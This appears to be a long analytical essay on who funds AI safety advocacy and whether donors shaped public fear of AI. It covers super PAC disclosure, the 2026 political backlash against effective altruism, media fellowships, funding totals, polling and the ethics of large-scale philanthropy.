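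OpenAI called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation". It had some reason to question the groups, since Encode had filed a brief in the case and Musk had been an early donor to the Future of Life Institute, another of the groups. Its questions about state legislation are harder to justify in a dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". A large company can easily pay for such a dispute, but a non-profit with a few employees may lose weeks of work to it, even if it has nothing to hide.

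Officials have mostly asked questions so far. In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to a federal standards agency to question its plans to fund AI safety research and raise concerns about RAND's work. In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Justice Department to ask whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, should have registered as a foreign agent. Both letters raised fair questions about transparency, but neither showed that a donor had dictated anyone's advice.

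The most serious threat of 2026 was reportedly aimed at non-profits outside AI safety. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), senators objected to reported Treasury plans to review the tax-exempt status of left-leaning groups such as the Open Society Foundations and to finish much of the work before the midterms. AI safety charities have reason to worry too, because the administration has attacked effective altruism, as Forlini describes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). A charity that lost its tax-exempt status would lose most of its foundation grants, and even a long review could scare donors away.

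### Should political donors be named?

The best argument for letting donors stay anonymous is that they might face retaliation if named. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because members had faced threats and lost jobs. An AI company employee who wants stricter rules for their employer might have a similar but milder fear.

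Some people who sympathise with AI safety still want the donors named. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out that Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue while hiding who pays for its election work. The group had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs by early 2026, and the total had reached $24.3 million by November. None of that money could have come from Anthropic's restricted gift, so other donors must have supplied it. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who openly gave $500,000 to the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

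Leading the Future names its main donors in its FEC filings, but its affiliate Build American AI does not name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

The case for anonymity is much weaker for a millionaire paying for campaign advertisements than for an ordinary member of a threatened group. Voters need to know who is trying to persuade them, and the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules by eight votes to one in *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that let companies spend on elections. Several Anthropic employees, including the alignment researcher Jan Leike, have given to the super PACs under their own names. Public First Action could keep its election money in a separate account and name everyone who gives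 that account more than, say, $10,000. People who fund only its policy work could remain anonymous.

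## Did a few donors create the public's fear of AI?

Donors paid for many of the organisations that warn about AI, but nobody has shown that they created the public's fear of it. In a Monmouth University poll in early 2015, when these donors had barely begun to fund the field, 44% of Americans said they were worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence. President Trump's administration has nevertheless used the accusation that donors created this fear as an argument against regulating AI.

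### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, gave the charge its name in November 2025, when he wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had created Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). "Doomer" is an unfriendly word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules for advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, who she estimates gave more than $1 billion in total. She calls the result a top-down movement. Someone who hears the same warning from a university lab, a think tank and a newsletter may think they are hearing three independent opinions when one donor paid for all three.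 Sacks went further and claimed that the money had changed public opinion, citing a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, replied that it sees enormous benefits in AI and that leaders in both parties share its concerns about the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors have had trouble spreading their own concerns. Adelstein also said that a risk does not become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. That is true, but it is still useful to know how many of the people warning about a risk share a funder.

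### The campaign of September 2026

The charge that a few donors created the public's fear of AI became a government campaign after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned on 8 September 2026. He posted a thread on X that has had more than 173 million views. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk then said that the industry needed ways to control the pace of AI development. Scribner reports that Trump compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian".

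A week later a memo was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO* that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it. The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare. It names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network.

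The memo is right about some of the personal ties, since Daniela Amodei's husband ran Open Philanthropy. But it exaggerates her brother's part in effective altruism, which Forlini traces to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Anthropic has tried to distance itself from the movement. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, says effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization".

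Some people who dislike effective altruism have no connection to Trump. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. The donor has a financial interest in the argument, and Sacks may have one too through his venture capital firm.

#### Who spread the backlash?

Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was driving the criticism online. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published by the newsletter Model Republic, he describes using keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X. He identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR. Each line of attack spiked just after Coxon resigned.

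Johnston concludes that an overlapping network generated and amplified much of the criticism. The network includes the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. He also finds that commentators with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

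This is decent evidence that people with a financial interest in light regulation helped spread the backlash. It is weaker evidence of coordination, because so many people saw the thread that critics who had never spoken to one another would also have started posting after it. Johnston chose accounts that were already promoting the story, so the sample cannot show what share of all criticism of AI safety came from the industry.

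Johnston is also a party to the dispute. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that investigates AI companies, and he discussed OpenAI's subpoenas against its non-profit critics in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics* (2025). Readers who ask who funds AI safety groups have the same reason to ask who funds Model Republic, which defends those groups, but its funding is unclear.

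### Reporters on a donor's payroll

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which started in 2022, pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms, including Bloomberg, TIME, The Verge and NBC News. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Coefficient is the largest funder. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to sixteen in 2025.

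In autumn 2025, Tarbell's fellow at NBC News reported on OpenAI's legal threats against its non-profit critics, including the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that NBC added a disclosure to the article after OpenAI complained. The complaint was fair, because readers should have known about the connection from the start, but it was about the reporter's funding and not the reporting.

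Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, says the centre never directs its fellows' assignments or angles. People at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Tani that their newsrooms' editors supervise the fellows. Tani found that the fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but he thinks editors should hesitate before taking reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

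Donors can influence coverage without directing any of it. Tarbell chooses people who want to write about AI's effects, and a newsroom that gets a free AI reporter will publish more about AI. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among the most common subjects. But many of its examples are about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating or data centres' energy use, and few of the stories appear to be about extinction. Campaigners with no ties to effective altruism raise the same problems.

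The review covered only Tarbell's fellows, so it cannot show whether they wrote more negatively than colleagues on the same desks. NBC announced large layoffs a month after its fellow arrived, which suggests that at least some of this reporting would not have existed without the grants. In September 2026, Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* extended the newspaper's accusation to other groups that warn about AI.

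Safety groups also back influencers and video makers who warn of extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area where a panel discussed how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. One panellist was Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic. This open persuasion fits Sacks's description better than the fellowships do.

### A grassroots group with a loan

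Critics have a stronger case about Humans First, which presents itself as a movement of conservative activists against "Big AI". Two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group in January 2026. The centre also gave it a start-up loan, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The centre is a non-profit that had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy by early 2024. Humans First launched in March with a left wing and a right wing. A month later it became purely conservative under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021.

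Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier and advises the pro-Trump group Innovation Council Action, called Humans First a fake grassroots movement in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. Kremer replied in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz and that he had given the Center for AI Safety nothing for several years. The reply does not settle the matter, because the loan to Humans First came from the centre. Kremer told Transformer that Humans First had not repaid the loan and declined to give the amount.

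The people at Humans First's protests seem to be genuine. In July, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 residents of a New Jersey county marching through heavy rain and wildfire smoke to oppose a local data centre. They were Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties, and those interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name. The organiser had joined after seeing a Facebook advertisement, but Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for it. Transformer is itself connected to the donors, since it is a Tarbell project and Coefficient is its main funder.

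Donors therefore helped create the organisation, and its origins were not obvious to the people who marched with it. But the residents' objection to a data centre in their town did not come from the donors.

### How much money is it?

Critics have published totals that range from $500 million to $43 billion, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | Who published it | What it includes |
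|---|---|---|
| About $500 million (2023) | Weiss-Blatt | Grants to groups concerned with AI risk |
| $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion | Weiss-Blatt | Two versions of that count, plus the Future of Life Institute's $665 million |
| $2.879 billion (October 2026) | Weiss-Blatt | Past grants, transfers between affiliated groups and projected commitments |
| $5.9 billion | Bull Moose Project | Six years of grants to all causes, political donations and lobbying |
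| $43 billion | Bull Moose Project | The $5.9 billion plus $37.8 billion of promised gifts |

The second total comes from a post on X by Weiss-Blatt, who noticed that the earlier counts had left out the cryptocurrency Buterin gave the institute. Including it is reasonable in a measure of the field's wealth. But the $665 million was the value of the gift, and a count of spending should include only what the institute later spent.

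Transfers between affiliates can inflate a total further. Suppose a donor gives $100 million to one charity, that charity passes $80 million to a sister charity, and the sister charity grants $50 million to researchers. Adding the three payments gives $230 million, although the donor gave only $100 million and the researchers received only $50 million.

Sacks's figure of $1 billion was nevertheless about right. Coefficient had committed about $850 million to AI safety by the end of 2025, and Tallinn's fund adds $85 million for 2024 and 2025 alone. Adding the more than $1 billion that Coefficient is on track to commit this year, and counting the institute's cryptocurrency in full, brings the total to about $2.6 billion, not far below Weiss-Blatt's latest figure. Much of this year's money cannot have had much effect on public opinion yet, because recipients have not spent it.

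Sacks's argument depends on how much money was spent on persuading the public, but none of these totals separates out that amount. Much of Coefficient's AI safety money pays for technical research, and a mathematician with a grant to study alignment may never speak to a journalist.

#### The $43 billion machine

The largest total comes from *The $43 Billion Machine* by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group that supports Trump's "America First" politics. The group shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*.

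Coefficient's grants make up $3.9 billion of the group's $5.9 billion, and they include money for malaria nets and campaigns for farm animals. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts AI safety at about 12% of the organisation's giving up to 2024. At that rate, AI safety would account for some $470 million of the $3.9 billion, though the share has since risen. The report's list of funders also includes Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a large Democratic donor. He was an early backer of OpenAI and has written a book about the good AI will do, so he is unlikely to be funding fear of it.

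The remaining $37.8 billion, 86% of the total, is money that nobody has given away yet. It equals 80% of the Anthropic founders' wealth when investors valued the company at $380 billion. The founders promised it to charity in general, so the total would include a founder's pledge even if all of it went to cancer research. The group acknowledges in its summary that the money depends on their giving pledges but assumes that it will be "politically aligned". In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti, the group's president, rounds the sum up to $40 billion and describes it as part of a fight to "manipulate American public opinion".

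The two documents also differ on whose political donations went 99.8% to Democrats. In the summary, the figure covers $611 million given by the whole donor network, while in the press release it covers only donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees.

### Did fear follow the money?

If donors created the fear, it should have grown as they spent more, and people in countries where they spend little should be less afraid. The table shows American polls alongside the funding. Pollsters asked different questions, so only figures from the same pollster are directly comparable.

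| Year | Money for AI safety | What Americans told pollsters |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk gives $10 million; Moskovitz and Tuna enter the field | 44% worry that AI could threaten humanity's existence (Monmouth) |
| 2021 | The Future of Life Institute receives $665 million in cryptocurrency | 37% are more concerned than excited about AI (Pew) |
| 2022 | The FTX Future Fund opens and collapses | 38% are more concerned than excited (Pew) |
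| 2023 | Open Philanthropy's total so far is $330 million | 55% worry about humanity's existence (Monmouth); 52% are more concerned than excited (Pew) |
| 2024 | Coefficient commits $168 million | 51% are more concerned than excited (Pew) |
| 2025 | Coefficient commits $351 million | 50% are more concerned than excited (Pew) |
| 2026 | Coefficient is on track for over $1 billion | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac); 63% see at least a moderate risk that it destroys humanity (Politico); 64% think it is developing too fast (AP-NORC) |

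Pew's figure jumped by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so millions of people were using a capable AI system for the first time. But donor-funded groups were also publicizing the risks of AI in those months. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Both received extensive press coverage.

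Monmouth's polls partly separate the effects of ChatGPT from those of the letters, which Pew's cannot do. Monmouth asked its question in January 2023, before either letter appeared, and found that worry had already risen from 44% to 55%.

Over the next two years, Coefficient's yearly commitments doubled, while Pew's figure fell slightly. Sacks could reply that grants take years to have an effect, or that without them people would have grown used to AI and stopped worrying. Polls can't rule out either possibility, but they do show that opinion has not simply tracked funding.

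The 2026 figures are high, but they do not clearly show a new level of fear. In May 2023, 61% of Americans had already told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten humanity's future. Public attention seems to have risen suddenly in September, though. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that the importance people attached to AI grew more in a week than in the previous year. Funding did not change that week, but an Anthropic employee had resigned, the heads of the largest AI companies were calling for caution, and AI agents had recently hacked outside companies. These events gave groups with existing staff and press contacts something to publicize, and those groups probably helped the story spread.

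Many voters were also thinking about their electricity bills. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll for the November midterms called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result cannot show how many voters were thinking about extinction and how many about their bills.

#### Other countries

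Sacks's comparison with China fails once other countries are included. His figures match those from a 2024 Ipsos survey. In that survey, 39% of Americans thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks, about the same as in Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%). The American figure had risen from 35% in 2022, while the supposed propaganda was reaching people. The gap with China also predates most of the funding. In a 2019 worldwide poll, only 9% of people in China expected AI to be mostly harmful, compared with 47% in North America and 49% in Latin America.

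In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. The donors discussed here have spent very little in Italy, Brazil, Greece or South Korea, and levels of concern in those four countries span almost the full range in the survey.

These countries are not fully independent tests, since Italians and Brazilians also read about American open letters and watch American films. But a campaign based mainly in Washington and San Francisco should have had its largest effect in the United States, yet Americans are about as worried as Greeks.

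### Can a warning change someone's mind?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the effect of headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits in three survey experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried participants more from the start.

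So a donor who pays for more such headlines could plausibly make the public more afraid. How much this explains depends on how many people see them and how long the effect lasts. If funded messages reached a tenth of American adults and made an extra 5% of that group worried, the share of all adults who are worried would rise by half a percentage point. To produce the 14-point jump of 2023, messages that reached half the country would have had to make an extra 28% of those who saw them worried.

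Extinction may also be a poor theme for a campaign. In a study of 3,467 British adults, it was the least mobilising of the AI themes tested. This result does not conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a message can frighten people without moving them to act. But it suggests that donors who wanted to start a mass movement would do better to fund messages about something else. Humans First seems to have reached the same conclusion, since it now concentrates on data centres.

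### Organisations, experts and advertisements

The money has most visibly affected the organisations and expert evidence that journalists rely on. The Center for AI Safety might not have been able to organise its 2023 statement without donors. But it did not have to pay the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to sign, and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, had just left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers.

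Some of the most quoted evidence of experts' fear has the same source of funding. AI Impacts, a research group that has received money from Open Philanthropy, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The typical respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. The respondents had all published at leading conferences, and donors did not choose them. However, most of those invited did not answer, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest. Without that money, journalists would have had less to quote, but the researchers would presumably have held the same opinions.

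Opponents of regulation have also paid for publicity. Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, launched a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy, as Pixel Envy notes. Technology companies spend heavily on advertising the benefits of their AI products. This spending does not seem to have made Americans more enthusiastic about AI, as it should have if money could easily change their opinions. Forlini observes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign against effective altruism.

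## Should very rich people decide which risks society works on?

Americans trust charities far more than they trust the rich people who fund them. Independent Sector, an association of non-profits, surveyed 3,000 US adults in 2026 and found that 56% had high trust in non-profits but only 29% in philanthropy (The NonProfit Times, *Americans Trust NPOs, Philanthropy, Not So Much*, 2026). Trust in philanthropy had fallen four points in a year, to its lowest level since 2021. Candid, which publishes data on charities, links the low figure to a wider loss of confidence in wealth and power. In the 2025 survey, 38% had high trust in private foundations and 29% in wealthy individuals who give (The NonProfit Times, *Americans Continue Their Trust In Nonprofits*). These figures leave out people with moderate trust, so they don't show that most Americans distrust donors.

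People who made their money in technology also start with little public trust. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33% of adults in a November 2026 Pew survey had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interest, the lowest share for any group Pew asked about.

Very few Americans know what effective altruism is. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults. Some 12% claimed to have heard of it, but 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. When respondents had to explain effective altruism in their own words, only 1–2% showed real knowledge of it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* argues that YouGov's 2023 figure of 22% for familiarity was far too high because people often claim to have heard of things they haven't.

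Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, answered this autumn's political attacks by saying that most people who know the movement's ideas support it (Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*). Rethink Priorities found that 65–70% of the people who knew of the movement viewed it favourably. But they made up only 1–2% of the 5,600 people surveyed, or about 60 to 110 people, and many of them probably learned about the movement because it appealed to them. Among people who had not heard of it, 57% liked a short description and 7% did not. The description mentioned evidence and cost-effective charities but not billionaires.

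The survey predates the government's campaign against effective altruism, which may have changed these figures a good deal. No public poll seems to have asked Americans whether they trust the donors who fund work on existential risk. Even if Americans trusted these donors, the donors could still have too much power.

### A public subsidy for private choices

Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that foundations answer to nobody. A company that sells things people don't want goes out of business, and voters can remove a politician who wastes money, but a foundation has no customers and faces no election. The people who see its mistakes most clearly are often grantees, who have reason not to criticize it because they hope for another grant.

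Taxpayers also contribute. When the founder in the earlier example gives $10 billion of shares to a public charity, the government loses about $3 billion in tax. The public in effect pays 30 cents of each dollar, and the founder chooses where all of it goes. The capital gains tax alone on the Anthropic founders' whole pledge would be about $37 billion. The real loss may be smaller, since a founder who never sold would not owe this tax, and US law erases the taxable gain when the owner dies.

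Reich nevertheless defends foundations that pay for long-term experiments. Because their shareholders want profits, companies avoid projects that take decades and often fail. Politicians avoid them because they have to win the next election. A foundation can take the risk, and if the experiment works, the public can decide through its government whether to adopt it. Andrew Carnegie's libraries came close to this model. He paid for the buildings, but a town had to provide the land and promise tax money every year to run the library, and some towns turned him down.

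This defence seems to fit extinction prevention well. Many of the people who would benefit are not yet born, so they cannot vote or pay for it, and governments and companies were spending very little on it when Moskovitz and Tuna entered the field in 2015. The defence fits less well now that several governments have AI safety institutes, AI companies do safety research, and legislators regularly debate AI. A donor who enters the field today is often taking a side in an existing public dispute.

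These experiments are also harder for the public to judge than a library is. Donors helped to start the work of testing AI models for dangerous abilities, which the British government has now taken up through its AI Security Institute. But voters can't tell whether a theory of alignment has made extinction less likely. And when the same donors pay for research, fellows in congressional offices and campaign advertisements, they help to shape how the public judges their own experiments. Reich's defence therefore applies much better to research and pilot projects than to super PACs.

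### Can a gift be wrong even if it works?

In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist at Ohio State University, argues that citizens should have an equal say over the things they share. A donor whose gift settles such a matter gets a larger say because they are rich. The gift is also paternalistic if the donor overrides recipients' wishes for what the donor thinks is their own good.

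In 2010 Mark Zuckerberg pledged $100 million to improve the public schools in Newark, New Jersey. Many residents learned of the plan when he announced it on Oprah Winfrey's television show, alongside the city's mayor and the state's governor. Harvard researchers later found that pupils were making faster progress in English but not in mathematics. On Saunders-Hastings's view, even much better results would not have resolved residents' complaint that nobody had consulted them.

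Her objection applies very widely to existential risk, but it is hard to act on. GiveDirectly can let each family decide how to spend its cash, whereas nobody can protect only the people who want protection from extinction. Somebody has to choose on behalf of billions of people, and the choice involves more than safety. Donors who fund research on making powerful AI safe usually expect companies to build it, while donors who fund a campaign for a ban want to stop them.

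Defenders can reply that a handful of AI companies already make such decisions for everyone, so a donor who funds those companies' critics spreads power more widely. This is a good reply for donors with no stake in the companies, but it is much less convincing for Anthropic's founders, who already have power as developers and would gain more of it by funding the people who judge developers. They could reduce the problem by giving money with few conditions to institutions they don't control.

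### Who decides what counts as an existential risk?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at existential-risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge respectively, raised a similar worry about their own field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that a small group of people with similar values has shaped how the field defines existential risk and which risks it studies.

Their main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition, under which humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach its potential, including its technological potential. If people gave up advanced technology for good and lived contentedly for another million years, this definition could count that as a catastrophe, though many people would be happy with that outcome. Researchers who start from this definition may give too little thought to the option of not building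 a dangerous technology.

Cremer and Kemp also argue that the field depends too heavily on funders who share these values. Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had warned them that they could lose funding if they criticised the movement's leading figures. The warnings are evidence that people in the field feared its donors, but they don't show that the donors would have retaliated. The paper was published even though Jaan Tallinn had co-founded Kemp's centre.

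The field is somewhat more varied now. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders often disagree about which groups deserve money, and some grantees want to ban the technology that others are trying to make safe. Thousands of Anthropic employees could also become donors, but they all passed the same company's hiring process and got rich from the same product, so they may not add many new points of view.

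Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues more bluntly that the movement's money increasingly goes to its own members. This is partly true of AI safety, which receives a growing share of the money and where grantmakers and researchers often belong to the same social circle. It is wrong about the movement's work on global health, which helps people outside the movement, such as families who sleep under donated bed nets. Singer cites GiveWell's figure of $1.4 billion for charities that it expects to save over 340,000 lives.

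#### The attack on the ideas

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and reject the ideas behind the field. Their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* is named after the initials of seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society.

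They argue that the same hope of perfecting humanity now drives companies to build artificial general intelligence. In their view, nobody can make such a system safe, because nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything. They want engineers to build systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose instead.

The historical argument is a weak reason to dismiss existential risk, because an idea with an ugly history can still be true. Most Americans who fear AI have probably never heard of these movements. The engineering argument is stronger and doesn't depend on the history. Resolution's founders, whom Coefficient funds, also complain that testing cannot show how a model will behave in new situations.

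Gebru and Torres are also right that some of the people who warned about powerful AI helped others build it. Open Philanthropy gave money to OpenAI, and Tallinn invested in Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that its listing will bring the movement billions of dollars. Whether it does depends on which causes the founders choose to fund.

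Critics of these donors often depend on other rich donors. Gebru's research institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million from several foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller. Some of the money for criticizing software founders therefore comes from older fortunes made in cars and oil. Defenders of philanthropy see this variety of funders as one of its main benefits, although views that no rich person wants to fund are still left out.

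### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Many critics think that concern about extinction draws attention away from other harms. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of AI companies, writes that this concern has often "eclipsed the long list of material harms" in policy fights.

Hoes and Gilardi ran preregistered experiments with headlines to test the claim that talk of extinction crowds out other worries. People who read about catastrophe did not become less concerned about immediate harms.

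This experiment is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people stop caring about present harms. But participants saw a few headlines and answered soon afterwards, while people who follow the news may read such stories for years. Participants could also rate every danger as serious, so the experiment cannot show which subjects lose out when a legislative committee has to choose which hearings to hold.

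In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher who sympathises with the safety field, examined policy, internet searches and the prospects of groups working on AI's present harms after the risk of extinction from AI became a major news story. He found little sign that present harms had lost attention. But interest in AI was growing so fast that both subjects could gain at once, so present harms might have gained even more without the talk of extinction.

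A $1 million donation to alignment takes money from AI ethics work, such as checking hiring software for bias, only if the donor would otherwise have funded that work. A donor like Tallinn, who gives mainly to prevent extinction, would probably have funded a different project on extinction.

#### Closer ties between government and industry

AI Now also argues that interest in existential risk among philanthropists and governments strengthened government ties with the AI industry. Most of the resulting safety measures were voluntary, and companies played a leading part in them. The American and British safety institutes worked with companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic on how to test models, so the industry helped write the standards for judging its own products.

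This argument does not depend on anyone forgetting about present harms, so Hoes and Gilardi's results do not count against it. It is also plausible because officials who want to examine the newest models need the companies' cooperation. But AI Now's account includes a large counterexample. In 2024, safety groups supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to document and review their risks. Much of the industry fought the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Even Anthropic opposed it at first and later gave it only hedged support. Companies worked closely with government while the measures were voluntary, but many resisted once safety groups asked for legal duties.

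### An old blog post about infants and adults

Some of the distrust is about the donors' values. In 2010 Dario Amodei, then a physics graduate student at Princeton, wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about how he had chosen a charity for his yearly donation. He had given $10,000 the year before. The post, *My donation for 2009*, compares Stop TB, which gave governments money to treat tuberculosis, mainly in adults, with VillageReach, which helped get vaccines to children.

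GiveWell estimated that preventing a death cost $150–750 through Stop TB and about $545 through VillageReach. Amodei thought an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse" than an infant's because adults have deeper experiences and relationships. By that measure, Stop TB did two to three times as much good per dollar. But he gave to VillageReach, hoping to save 20 children. He chose it partly because fewer things could go wrong in its work and partly because he wanted to reward a small charity for being careful.

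*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, posted the comparison on X as an example of the "insane beliefs" of people at Anthropic. The line makes Amodei sound indifferent to babies when read alone, but the full post it comes from explains why he paid to vaccinate them.

People who study such choices disagree, but Amodei's view was not unusual among them. One reader commented that no parent would accept that view. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, replied that a committee of the US Institute of Medicine had judged the death of a 20-year-old to be about twice as great a loss as the death of an infant. Toby Ord, a founder of Giving What We Can, pointed out that a child who survives has more years left to live than an adult.

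People in poor countries may rank these deaths differently. In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight, working with GiveWell, asked roughly 2,000 people in poor communities in Ghana and Kenya about such trade-offs. Respondents generally valued saving young children more than saving adults. GiveWell used their answers, along with the views of donors and staff, to set the values in its calculations. This partly answers Saunders-Hastings's objection, although recipients still don't control the money.

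A student's opinion about how to give away $10,000 affects few people, but Amodei's share of the founders' pledge is now worth about $22 billion. Suppose a donor with $1 billion can fund a programme that saves infants or one that saves adults, both for $5,000 per life. A donor who values the two equally has no reason to prefer either programme, but one who values adults even 1% more will give everything to the second for as long as the costs stay equal, and that small difference will decide which 200,000 people live. Donors to existential-risk work face a similar choice between people alive today and people who might live in the future, whom nobody can survey.

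### Does giving buy a good reputation?

Pillai (2026), in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, calls giving by AI companies "a form of reputation management". Pillai argues that these companies expect people to blame them for lost jobs and for data centres that use up local resources, so they give money away to soften the anger. Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund a month before its stock-market listing and less than six weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation drew attention to the dangers of AI. Almost immediately afterwards, Elon Musk promised every child in the United States a share in his company SpaceX, a gift worth around $10 billion in total.

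The timing is suspicious, but Anthropic would have had an ordinary reason to announce the fund before the listing even if it cared nothing about its image. A company that plans to set aside 5% of its shares should tell investors before they buy, because the plan affects what their shares are worth.

Amodei's argument for giving is that AI could concentrate wealth enough to "break society". According to Fore, he noted in January that Musk's fortune of nearly $700 billion already exceeded John D. Rockefeller's at its height, before most of AI's economic effects had arrived. Amodei started donating to charities for poor countries in 2006, long before he had a company to protect, which is good evidence that he is sincere. His early donations are weaker evidence about the fund, because it belongs to a company whose directors also have commercial reasons to want public goodwill.

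Other critics think the donors may be fooling themselves. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified their hoarding of wealth. The philosopher Kathleen Stock argues in *Effective Altruism’s big payday* (2026) that people who judge actions by their results can easily persuade themselves that whatever suits them is good for everyone. Sam Bankman-Fried's career makes this worry hard to dismiss. But if critics see greed behind both keeping money and giving it away, no evidence could count in a donor's favour. A better test is how much the founders keep and whether they give up control of the rest.

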